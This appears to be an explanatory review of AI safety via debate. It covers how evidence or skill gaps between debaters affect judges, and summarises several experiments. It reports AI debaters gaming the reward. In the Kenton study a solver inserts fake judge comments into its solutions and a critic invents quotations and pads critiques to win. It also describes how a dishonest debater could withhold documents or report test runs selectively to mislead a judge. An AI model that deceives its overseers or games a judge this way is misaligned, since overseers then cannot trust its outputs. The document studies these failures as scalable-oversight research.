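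A third remedy is to repeat the whole debate and average the results. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debate each question. They trained four smaller models to answer the questions using debate transcripts, and averaged their predictions. This worked better when each small model had its own transcript, generated with a different random seed, than when all four shared one. Repeated debates evidently brought out different information, but Lang and colleagues note that this method takes much more computation.

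Taking the majority verdict of several debates helps only when the honest debater usually wins. If it wins 70% of debates, the majority verdict of nine independent debates is right 90% of the time. If it wins only 30%, because it finds the decisive flaw in only 30% of runs, the majority verdict is right 10% of the time. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that when a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more votes makes that answer more likely to win.

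In the same nine debates, though, there is a 96% chance that at least one honest debater finds the flaw. If the judge can check the flaw, organisers should therefore let a single confirmed refutation outweigh any number of debates in which nobody raised it. When the judge can't check it, a majority vote may be all they can use.

Sampling alone doesn't give a liar a dependable advantage. A liar with one draft can't tell what its opponent will overlook, and the opponent can usually reduce the risk of missing the flaw by trying again. The advantage becomes dependable if the liar can search through many more drafts than the honest debater has attempts at a reply, or if it finds a flaw that almost no run of the model would notice. Equal sampling budgets help with the extra drafts, but no budget helps a debater who has no chance of finding the flaw on any attempt. A debater who has never seen the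 document that refutes the lie is usually in that position.

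## Different documents, searches and tool results

AI debaters that work as agents can open files, search the web, run programs and keep notes from earlier work. Any of these can give one debater a fact that its opponent cannot recall or deduce. The damage depends on whether anyone else can still access the evidence.

### One test run, three kinds of private fact

Suppose a coding agent has rewritten the program that calculates a company's invoices, and two debaters are arguing about whether the new version is safe to release. It isn't, because it gets refunds wrong. One debater ran the program's 212 tests and saw the refund test fail, while the other hasn't run anything.

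Both debaters can reproduce the failure if they can open the same code, use the same test machine and get the same result every time. If the honest debater reports the failure, its opponent can't successfully deny it. If the dishonest debater ran the tests and says they all passed, the honest debater can refute this within minutes by rerunning them, as long as it thinks to do so.

But perhaps the tests used customer data that the company has since deleted, so nobody can repeat the run. The test machine wrote a log that the debaters can't edit, and the judge can confirm the failure in seconds once a debater points to the right line. An honest debater who has the log does this and wins. If only the dishonest debater has the log, that debater can truthfully show the judge 211 lines marked "passed", and neither the judge nor the honest debater knows that there is a failure to look for.

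Suppose the program crashed once during the run, the machine kept no log, and only the debater's own notes mention the crash. Running the tests again would do little to confirm or refute the debater's claim. If the program crashes on average once in 200 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 20 new runs will all pass, so a clean set of runs is very weak evidence that the debater made the crash up.

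| Private fact | Only the honest debater has it | Only the dishonest debater has it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Anyone can confirm its report | The honest debater can find it by running the same test |
| Checkable | It can show the judge | It stays hidden unless the honest debater learns where to look |
| One-off | The judge has only its word | It stays hidden |

The set-up often matters more than the fact. The judge could have checked the crash if the machine had logged it, and the honest debater could have repeated the failed test if the company had kept the data.

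### Revealing part of something large

Irving and colleagues allow for questions that involve more material than a judge can read. One example is whether a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Another is which article about cats is the best on the internet. The debaters reveal small parts of this material in their statements, such as one region of the picture or part of a web page. They can also reveal parts of a long answer. If Bob's answer is a 100-page summary of a central bank's policy, Alice can show the judge the paragraph that is wrong.

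The revealed context must be something that "cannot be a lie", and the paper's example of a case that fails this condition is a coin that is never revealed. A debater can lie when describing a patch of sky, but not when software copies the pixels straight from the original. A coin in a box meets the condition if a debater can open the box in front of the judge, but a coin that one debater glimpsed before somebody pocketed it doesn't. The unlogged crash also fails the condition.

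Both debaters receive the question, which includes the picture and the web pages. So the rule is about showing a judge selected parts of something both debaters have, and it doesn't help with a file that only one of them has. The internet example is less clear, since each debater will read only a tiny part of the internet, and they may well read different parts.

Irving and colleagues also consider debaters who use information from past debates. They argue that this doesn't change optimal play, because a debater in a repeated zero-sum game loses nothing by treating each debate separately. That seems right for memories of how an opponent likes to argue. But it doesn't cover cases where only one debater remembers last night's crash, because the two then have different information about the question itself.

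### One oracle for everyone

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle that represents mainly human judgement, but also search results, sensor readings and the outputs of other software. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation and the judge needs much less.

In this model, both debaters and the judge receive the same question x and query the same oracle O. Debater A's messages come from Aᴼ(x, messages so far), debater B's come from Bᴼ(x, messages so far), and judge V's verdict is Vᴼ(x, all messages).

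In one version of the protocol, the verifier checks only the step of debater A's computation that debater B disputes, so it needs only a fixed number of oracle queries. But B must also query the oracle to recognise the false step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate a related protocol with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A searches the literature, drops studies with clear flaws and analyses the rest, while B checks each step. If A drops a study and estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed, B can object, and human raters then look at the study. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. This works well for disputes about a study's quality. But if A's search found a study that B's missed, A could leave it off the list and B would not notice.

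A shared oracle is a more natural assumption for human judgement than for search results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, in practice, a debater "queries" human judgement by predicting what a person would say, using what it learned in training. Two copies of one model should make similar predictions. But neither can predict a noon thermometer reading or the contents of a new warehouse memo from training, so each has to check.

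The theorems don't guarantee anything if the debaters have different oracles. Suppose a company's files contain a stock report, but A claims to have searched them and found none. B's source doesn't contain the report, so B doesn't object. The judge can search the complete files but checks only a step that B disputes, so the false claim stands. If A instead honestly says the report exists and B wrongly objects, the judge looks it up and rules for A. The protocol can therefore work when the honest debater has the better source, provided the judge can query that source too.

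People who use the trained system would have even less protection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose running the debate without human feedback once the system is in use, and trusting A's output unless B points out a flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how sensitive a computation is to its oracle. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the oracle's answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final "yes" by less than K × δ. With K = 5 and δ = 0.02, the final probability changes by less than 10 percentage points. This bound may help when debaters' sources differ slightly, but not when one debater is missing a memo. If the oracle is asked whether the memo exists, one source always gives "yes" and the other always gives "no", so δ is 1 and the bound is useless for any K of 1 or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an approximately correct oracle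 would be enough for the debaters.

Theorists say that a result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute consider this property essential for AI safety. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, but the matching theorem for a single AI system that tries to convince a judge doesn't. Because relativising assumes a shared oracle, it doesn't show that DEBATE = PSPACE still holds when each debater has its own.

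In online comments on prover-estimator debate, Irving explains that Alice and Bob can call the same set of functions, which corresponds to their being the same model or similar ones. He thinks the argument needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" invariant, and that letting Bob read Alice's context is one way to get it.

Chen and colleagues try to avoid using a second debater, partly because they doubt that two AI models would have equal abilities. Their judge spot-checks oracle answers reported by a single AI system. One of their methods works for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers is wrong. In a simplified version, if the result stays the same despite errors in 5% of the answers, a liar must falsify more than 5% to change it. Sixty random checks will then catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time. The pump delivery case, however,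 depends on a single memo, and 60 random checks among 10,000 files would include that memo 0.6% of the time.

### Who has the text in the main experiments

In the best-known debate experiments, both debaters can read any text that is hidden from the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science-fiction stories. Khan and colleagues used stories from the same collection, with language models as debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, three of which come with an article.

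| Experiment | What both debaters have | What the judge has | Known differences between the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The whole story | Arguments and short quotations | Assigned answers; they are different people |
| Khan and colleagues | The whole story | Arguments and short quotations | Assigned answers, private scratchpads |
| Kenton and colleagues, with an article | The whole article | Arguments and short quotations | Assigned answers, private reasoning |
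| Kenton and colleagues, without an article | The question and any image | The same question and image, plus the arguments | Assigned answers, private reasoning |

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate clearly beat direct answering only when the judge lacked an article that the debaters had. Khan and colleagues also matched debaters of unequal strength, but every debater had the full text. These experiments therefore test whether two informed debaters can help an uninformed judge, but not what happens when one debater lacks a relevant page.

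Debaters with the same text didn't always make equal use of it. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. All of that evidence was in the story the debater had read.

More recent work keeps the same design. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects of a crime. Both have equal access to a fixed pool of evidence for each story, and neither may bring in anything from outside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that restricting a judge to short quotations is an artificial way to imitate the gap between people and superhuman AI, but this point is also about the judge's disadvantage.

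Few experiments, if any, seem to give opposing debaters different documents. A direct test would be easy to set up. Researchers could remove the decisive page from the honest debater's copy of the story in some debates and from the dishonest debater's copy in others, then compare the judge's accuracy with that in ordinary debates.

### What a verified quotation proves

In all three experiments with hidden texts, the judge can trust the debaters' verified quotations. Michael and colleagues' debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of exact quotations, which the website highlighted in yellow. The two debaters together could therefore reveal up to about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Khan and colleagues used a tool that marked quotations as verified if they directly matched the text and as unverified otherwise, and they told the judge to trust only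 verified quotations.

Verifying quotations stops a debater from inventing a passage. It proves that the quoted words appear in the document, but not that the document is true or that the words mean what the debater claims. Suppose the dishonest debater quotes a warehouse memo, "Forty pumps arrived on Monday." The quotation is real, but the next sentence says that another customer has reserved all forty.

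An opponent with the same memo can quote the next sentence. The honest debater could always do this in the experiments, and the good results probably depend on it. If only the dishonest debater has the memo, the tool still marks the quotation as verified, but the honest debater can't quote the rest. Verified quotations might then help the dishonest debater, because the judge has been told to trust them. A simple remedy is to give the opponent the entire document whenever a debater quotes from it.

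A small experiment in 2026 tested a different way for the judge to check the debaters' claims. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, both given the description of the relevant world, debated each question three times. Before giving a verdict, the judge could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions about their claims to another model that had the same description. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

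| Questions the judge could ask | Judge as capable as the debaters (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

A few checks made the judges worse. (The figure for 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, in which one would expect less than one loss even without checks.) The larger judge was more often misled by a wrong "no". For instance, it asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether there was a dispute. The checker answered "no" instead of saying that the text didn't address this, and the judge lost confidence in the honest debater. The smaller judge more often confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, and then believed the rest of that debater's case.

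So even a checkable fact is useful only if the judge asks the right question and understands the answer. In this experiment the checks came after the debate, when the honest debater could no longer explain that the "no" applied to only two words. Letting the debaters propose checks and respond to the results would probably help.

### Agents that hold different evidence

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) splits evidence between AI agents that work together. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks based on the "hidden profile" experiments of social psychology. Every agent in a group gets the same facts, which favour a wrong answer, and some information of its own. The agents can find the right answer only by combining what they know, and nobody tells them that their information differs.

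In one task, four agents decide where to send people in an emergency. The shared facts make West City and East Town look better than North Hill, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. But each agent also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway.

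Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Groups with split facts were right only 30.1% of the time after a discussion. To find out why, Li and colleagues changed how the agents shared information on 18 of the tasks:

| How the agents shared information | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Each shares one or two facts and a reason to doubt the favourite, for two rounds | 80.0% | 72.7% |
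| Each agent's first message automatically includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reason well enough once the facts had been shared, but in free discussion they mostly talked about what they all already knew and agreed too soon. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups also spent much more of their discussion on common information than on information only one member had.

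HiddenBench can't show whether debaters would share more or less information than these groups did, because its agents cooperate. All four are trying to find the right answer, so when they leave out a fact it is by accident. A debater defending East Town who knew about the fire would leave it out on purpose, while one defending North Hill would have a strong reason to mention it that a cooperating agent might lack.

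Li and colleagues told some agents to dissent. With GPT-4.1, one dissenter in a group of four raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one dissenter lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. But nobody trained these agents to win or rewarded them for hiding facts.

Advice that suits a cooperative group can also be wrong for a debate. *BASIS* (2026), which reuses the 65 tasks, tests an instruction to consider what other agents may know or lack, and to avoid treating disagreement as deception. This instruction is sensible when everyone is trying to help. But in a debate with assigned sides, one debater is always defending a false answer, so the judge has to work out whether a disagreement comes from a lie or from a document that only one side has read.

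Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, deliberately split evidence between agents to improve answers when a search returns documents that contradict each other. Their system, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate agent, and all the agents run the same model. Each agent answers from its own document, then an aggregator (another call to a language model) summarises the answers and explains its conclusion. The agents read this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

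For example, a search for Michael Jordan's year of birth might return one page about the basketball player, born in 1963, one about a professor with the same name, born in 1956, and one with the false year 1998. The system should report both correct years and drop the false one. On a test where misinformation conflicts with a single correct answer, MADAM-RAG with Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.1%, compared with 27.3% when the same model read all the documents at once. On Wang and colleagues' own harder test, which mixes ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents, MADAM-RAG scored 34.4%, compared with 32.6%. Every method became less accurate as the number of false documents increased.

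So giving copies of a model different documents can help. Wang and colleagues point out that a model reading everything together may overlook the one page about the professor, whereas MADAM-RAG gives that page its own agent. But this "debate" is cooperative too. An agent with a false document repeats it in good faith and can drop it when the others disagree. It may also be badly outnumbered, as in *Architecture Matters* (2026), which tests MADAM-RAG with ten agents, only one of which has a false document. A judge with two debaters has no such majority to rely on.

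### Making evidence common

The most direct remedy is a common evidence record, a file that both debaters can read. Software adds every document, search result and program output that either debater receives, along with any notes they bring from earlier work. With this record, the honest debater could have read about the refund failure no matter who ran the tests.

The copying should be automatic. When Li and colleagues only told GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3% to 46.7%, far below what automatic disclosure achieved on the larger set. Unlike those agents, a dishonest debater has a reason to withhold information.

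A shared record creates some new problems. A debater could bury a damaging page by opening thousands of others, so the record needs a size limit or a good search tool. A debater could also open a new document on its last turn, so the opponent should get a reply after every new entry. A dishonest debater who knows that its opponent will see everything may avoid opening a document that might hurt its case, though this is less serious if the honest debater can open that document too. Even with a shared record, a debater may fail to notice what is in it.

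Logging tool calls and making them repeatable helps deal with selective reporting. Suppose the new invoice program fails its tests 80% of the time. A debater who runs the tests ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one pass, and can truthfully report that the tests passed. A log of all ten runs exposes this. To make a run repeatable, the log also needs the exact command, the program version, the input data and any random seed. Search results need a saved copy, because the same search may return different pages later. Some actions can't be repeated. If a debater phones the warehouse manager and gets a candid answer, the manager may be more careful when the opponent calls. A recording would at least let the judge check what was said.

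Equal search budgets are fairer than unequal ones, but they don't give debaters equal knowledge. If each search has an independent 30% chance of finding a given memo, a debater who gets five searches finds it 83% of the time. With two such debaters, there is a 28% chance that exactly one of them finds it. If they pool the results of all ten searches, both have the memo 97% of the time. Real copies of one model would probably try similar searches, so pooling would help less, but still be better than keeping each debater's results private.

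Finally, the judge could ignore any private claim that a debater can't support. This would stop debaters from winning with invented memos and crashes. It also fits the economic results on provable evidence, which apply only to claims that somebody can prove. But it wouldn't stop a dishonest debater from withholding a real document.

The rule also excludes true information, such as the unlogged crash, a sensor reading that nobody saved, a remark in an unrecorded phone call, and anything a debater remembers from a job whose files are gone. Rare failures are especially likely to be excluded because they are hard to reproduce, and people may particularly want to hear about them before releasing a program.

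How much information the judge loses by ignoring such reports depends on how often debaters invent them. Suppose unsafe and safe programs are equally common, and the debater arguing against release reports an unlogged crash for 60% of unsafe programs and 20% of safe ones. A report should then raise the judge's belief that the program is unsafe from 50% to 75%, but under the rule it stays at 50%. If such reports win debates, however, training will encourage debaters to invent more of them, until the reports carry no information and the judge loses nothing by ignoring them.

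A judge can avoid some of the loss by investigating an unsupported claim while still giving it no weight in the verdict. If the crash does happen once in 200 runs, 600 logged runs have a 95% chance of reproducing it. The judge can check the unrecorded phone call only if the person on the other end is willing to repeat what they said.

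## Training and roles that make one debater stronger

Two debaters can read the same files and still be badly matched if training has made one of them better at finding the decisive fact or using it. This is a skill gap, whereas a knowledge gap means that one debater has never had the fact. In the warehouse example, a debater without the stock memo has a knowledge gap. A debater with the memo has a skill gap if it can't match the part numbers to the order form, or if it finds the missing pump but explains the problem so badly that the judge ignores it.

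The judge can't easily tell these cases apart, because a false claim goes unrefuted in all of them. But more practice or more attempts can close only a skill gap.

### Three ways to train two debaters

In the simplest setup, one model plays both sides of a symmetric game, so it can use what it learns on one side when it plays the other. It may still argue better for some answers than for others. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when defending the wrong answer, and reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and choosing more plausible wrong answers. Developers had already trained these models on human feedback, which tends to make models honest, so the honest side's advantage may come partly from that training and not from debate. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models.

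Debaters trained by self-play can also lose a skill they once learned. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying. The two copies of the model know the same facts throughout. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the model sometimes prevents the cycle.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that self-play training made judges more accurate, after earlier attempts to train debaters had produced no significant gain. It adds that debates between better models should produce more accurate verdicts as long as the models' ability to refute arguments improves along with their ability to make them. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee this, since both copies could become excellent at making arguments but be poor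 at refuting them.

The second arrangement also uses one set of weights, but gives the copies different prompts and roles. Usually one copy solves a problem and the other criticises the solution. The model is trained and rewarded separately for each role, so it may become much better at one than the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that learning one role may also interfere with learning the other. Separate weights would avoid this interference but take twice the memory.

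In the third arrangement, the debaters are separately trained models, so one may know things the other doesn't. Suppose a company trains its own solver on five years of shipping records and uses another developer's model as the critic. What the solver learned from those records is in its weights, so it won't appear in a log of opened files. The critic might know less about the company's shipping but still be the more skilled debater.

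A related method trains models with opposite aims but never lets them answer each other. In the prover-verifier games of Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), a "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that a small verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong ones that it accepts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that these games are designed to make reasoning easy to follow, not to make conclusions true. Since only the verifier can reject the sneaky prover's solutions, the games also can't show what happens when an opponent lacks a refutation.

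### The first word and the last word

Even perfectly matched debaters can have unequal chances if they speak in turn. Suppose both have read every document about the pump, and the dishonest debater, speaking last, says that the supplier promised a replacement yesterday. The honest debater knows that no document mentions such a promise, but has no turn left to say so.

Irving and colleagues expected that an advantage for the first or second speaker would be easy to measure. Each of their three remedies has a cost:

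- **Simultaneous statements.** Both debaters write each statement before seeing the other's. The game is then symmetric, but it may be noisier and harder to learn. Either side can also still tell a lie in the last round that nobody answers.
- **Two debates.** The debaters swap places for a second debate on the same question, and the judge decides who did better overall. The judge has to read twice as much.
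- **A handicap.** In Go, the second player gets 6.5 extra points. A debate judge would have to give scores instead of just naming a winner, and Irving and colleagues weren't sure how to ask people for such scores.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared debates in which models spoke in turn with debates in which they spoke simultaneously. Four language models debated moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. Each pair of models held 290 debates in which they spoke in turn. If the order didn't matter, the second speaker would have won about 145 of them, but it won significantly more in five of the six pairings.

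This might be a benefit of replying last, or the judge might favour whatever it reads last. In the simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues could swap the order of the two arguments and ask the judge again. They couldn't do this when the debaters spoke in turn, because the second argument replies to the first.

The 2018 remedies fit a solver and a critic less well. A critic can't criticise a solution it hasn't read, so the first exchange can't be simultaneous. If the two swap roles, the judge has a different solution to consider, and the critic still speaks second.

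A fixed handicap may have no effect in training. If a debater's reward is its share of the judge's votes, adding 0.1 to the solver's reward and subtracting 0.1 from the critic's in every debate doesn't change either side's best strategy. A handicap changes behaviour only if it changes who wins or limits what a debater can do.

### One model as solver and critic

In a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested the second arrangement at a larger scale than earlier work. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, while the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

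In the main version, a debate went as follows:

1. Alice, the solver, reasoned privately and then wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, read the problem and the solution, reasoned privately, and wrote a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right.
4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest. If she won six of the eight, she got 0.75 and he got 0.25.

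About half of each training batch was used to train the model as Alice and half to train it as Bob. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers.

When Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 77.3%, compared with 74.7% for debate and 72.6% for RLAIF. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF, which uses an AI judge without a critic, and training with the answer key. The figures come from four debate runs, three RLAIF runs and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

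The researchers care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. As training continued, accuracy fell under RLAIF but levelled off under debate. Someone training a model on questions without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than its two-percentage-point advantage suggests.

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments into her solutions written as if the judge or Bob had made them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop these habits when she trained with Bob, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

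Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. He pointed out steps that Alice had in fact skipped, which the judge found convincing, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He was prompted either to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice, but he ended up behaving the same way with both prompts because the reward was the same. A prompt that describes two fair and complementary roles is therefore a poor guide to how the debaters will behave after training.

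Kenton and colleagues needed the word limits because, in preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured long critiques, and Bob won on almost every problem. In a blog post about the study, they add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. They think debate training produces a critic that exploits the judge by default, unless something restrains the players.

Bob had the same weights as Alice and had read the same problem, so he didn't win these debates by knowing more mathematics. But he could fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she had to write one that would survive any critique he might choose. Kenton and colleagues partly accept this imbalance because users of the finished model see only Alice's first answer. The researchers are content for Bob to act like a determined defence lawyer, or even to lie, as long as this pushes Alice towards correct solutions.

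The word limit stops Bob from overwhelming the judge, but it also creates a small skill gap in Alice's favour. If Bob finds a subtle error that takes 300 words to explain, he knows enough to refute Alice but doesn't have the space to do it.

Kenton and colleagues also tried letting Alice give a rebuttal after the critique. They weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under fifty words. With this weaker judge, debate worked better with the rebuttal than without it, and both versions worked better than RLAIF. The weaker judge with a rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with only a critique. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

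The arguments got worse in these runs. Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice's rebuttals included capital letters and accusations against him. A debater usually needs a private fact to lie without being caught. Bob was misquoting a text that everyone could see, so a program that checks quotations would have caught him immediately.

Kenton and colleagues describe three sets of experiments on the source of the benefit, and the results don't fully agree. In their own preliminary tests, critics that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than RLAIF, which suggests that Bob has to keep improving as she does. They also compared solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Both improved at first and then levelled off, and neither fell into the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared. But they also cite an experiment that selected the best of many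 sampled arguments instead of training the model. In that experiment, adding a critic helped, but improving the critic added little. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, so it may understate what a trained critic learns.

### A solver can improve while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In that study the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on.

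A calculation with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose 70% of the solver's answers are right, and the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdict is then correct only 42.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. But the judge accepts 20% of right answers and only 5% of wrong ones, so the solver still gains by being right.

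The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the results. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a stronger model, and they limited the critic's visible words. It isn't clear which difference mattered most. In both experiments, the solver and critic had the same weights and the same problem, so the critic's advantage came from what it could get the judge to believe.

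### A critic has to beat the judge

A stronger critic may either expose errors or mislead the judge. Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that would predict which will happen, without training any models. One model played both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The solver, critic and judge could all see the task and the proposed answer.

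The game was less adversarial than a strict debate, because the critic could agree with the solver and they could both win or both lose. Elasky and colleagues compared it with consultancy by the solver alone. They scored the judge by giving equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without a critic | Judge did its own checking, with a critic |
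|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(The last two columns cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. The changes in the bottom two rows are too small to distinguish from chance, and the gain in the top row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge.)

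Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the top three rows and both failed in the bottom two, where the critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers.

In every row, the debaters were better at solving problems than the judge, and every model was better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Neither condition was enough, since both also held in the bottom two rows.

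The experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because it has only five pairings and the two conditions always hold or fail together. A later post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the dividing line as a minimum level of judge capability. That level can't depend simply on how many problems the judge can solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its puzzles alone and benefited from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and didn't, although the puzzles were much harder.

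In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. This helps when the critic is right, but the judge will probably miss whatever the critic misses. Rebuttals didn't help, since judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more text.

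The solver and the critic were copies of one model here, so they could know the same things. Debate still succeeded in three pairings and failed in two, which means shared weights don't predict whether the critic will be useful.

### Matches between unequal models

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament in 2024 between 20 debaters of different strengths. They built the debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each could choose from and whether it could revise them after criticism. Every debater could read the story the question was about, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

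Each debater got two Elo ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 points, 76%. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters.

This is evidence for the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it doesn't make unequal matches safe. Suppose, for illustration, that having the correct answer is worth 100 points. On this scale, the honest debater would win 64% of debates against an equally skilled liar. Against a liar who is 200 points stronger in general, it would be 100 points behind and win only 36%. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts, but they measured debates between copies of the same model,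 so the finding doesn't cover a strong liar facing a weak honest opponent.

The debaters in these matches differed mostly in skill. Stronger debaters used more quotations that matched the story, and weaker ones were more likely to invent quotations. When human judges picked the wrong answer in a debate, the most common cause was that the honest debater had argued its case poorly, usually because it chose poor quotations even though it had read the story, which contained better ones.

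Carro and colleagues found similarly large differences on questions of opinion. In simultaneous debates, with each model arguing both sides of every question, OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time and GPT-4o 69% of the time. Better arguing is a more likely explanation than greater knowledge, because most of the questions were short moral dilemmas that stated all the relevant facts. But the models come from different training runs, so o3 might have won partly because it knew more.

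### When a model argues against its own view

In many experiments, researchers assign the sides, so one copy of a model defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other defends one it would have rejected. Carro and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference.

They began with 300 questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a minor offender go. They asked each of the four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145. In the debates, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs.

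Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. Their data also makes another explanation plausible. The judge picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its simultaneous debates on average, whoever was arguing, so its opinions evidently mattered a lot. If the debaters' beliefs tended to match the judge's, as one would expect with the bribe, a debater who argued for its own belief would usually be arguing for what the judge already thought.

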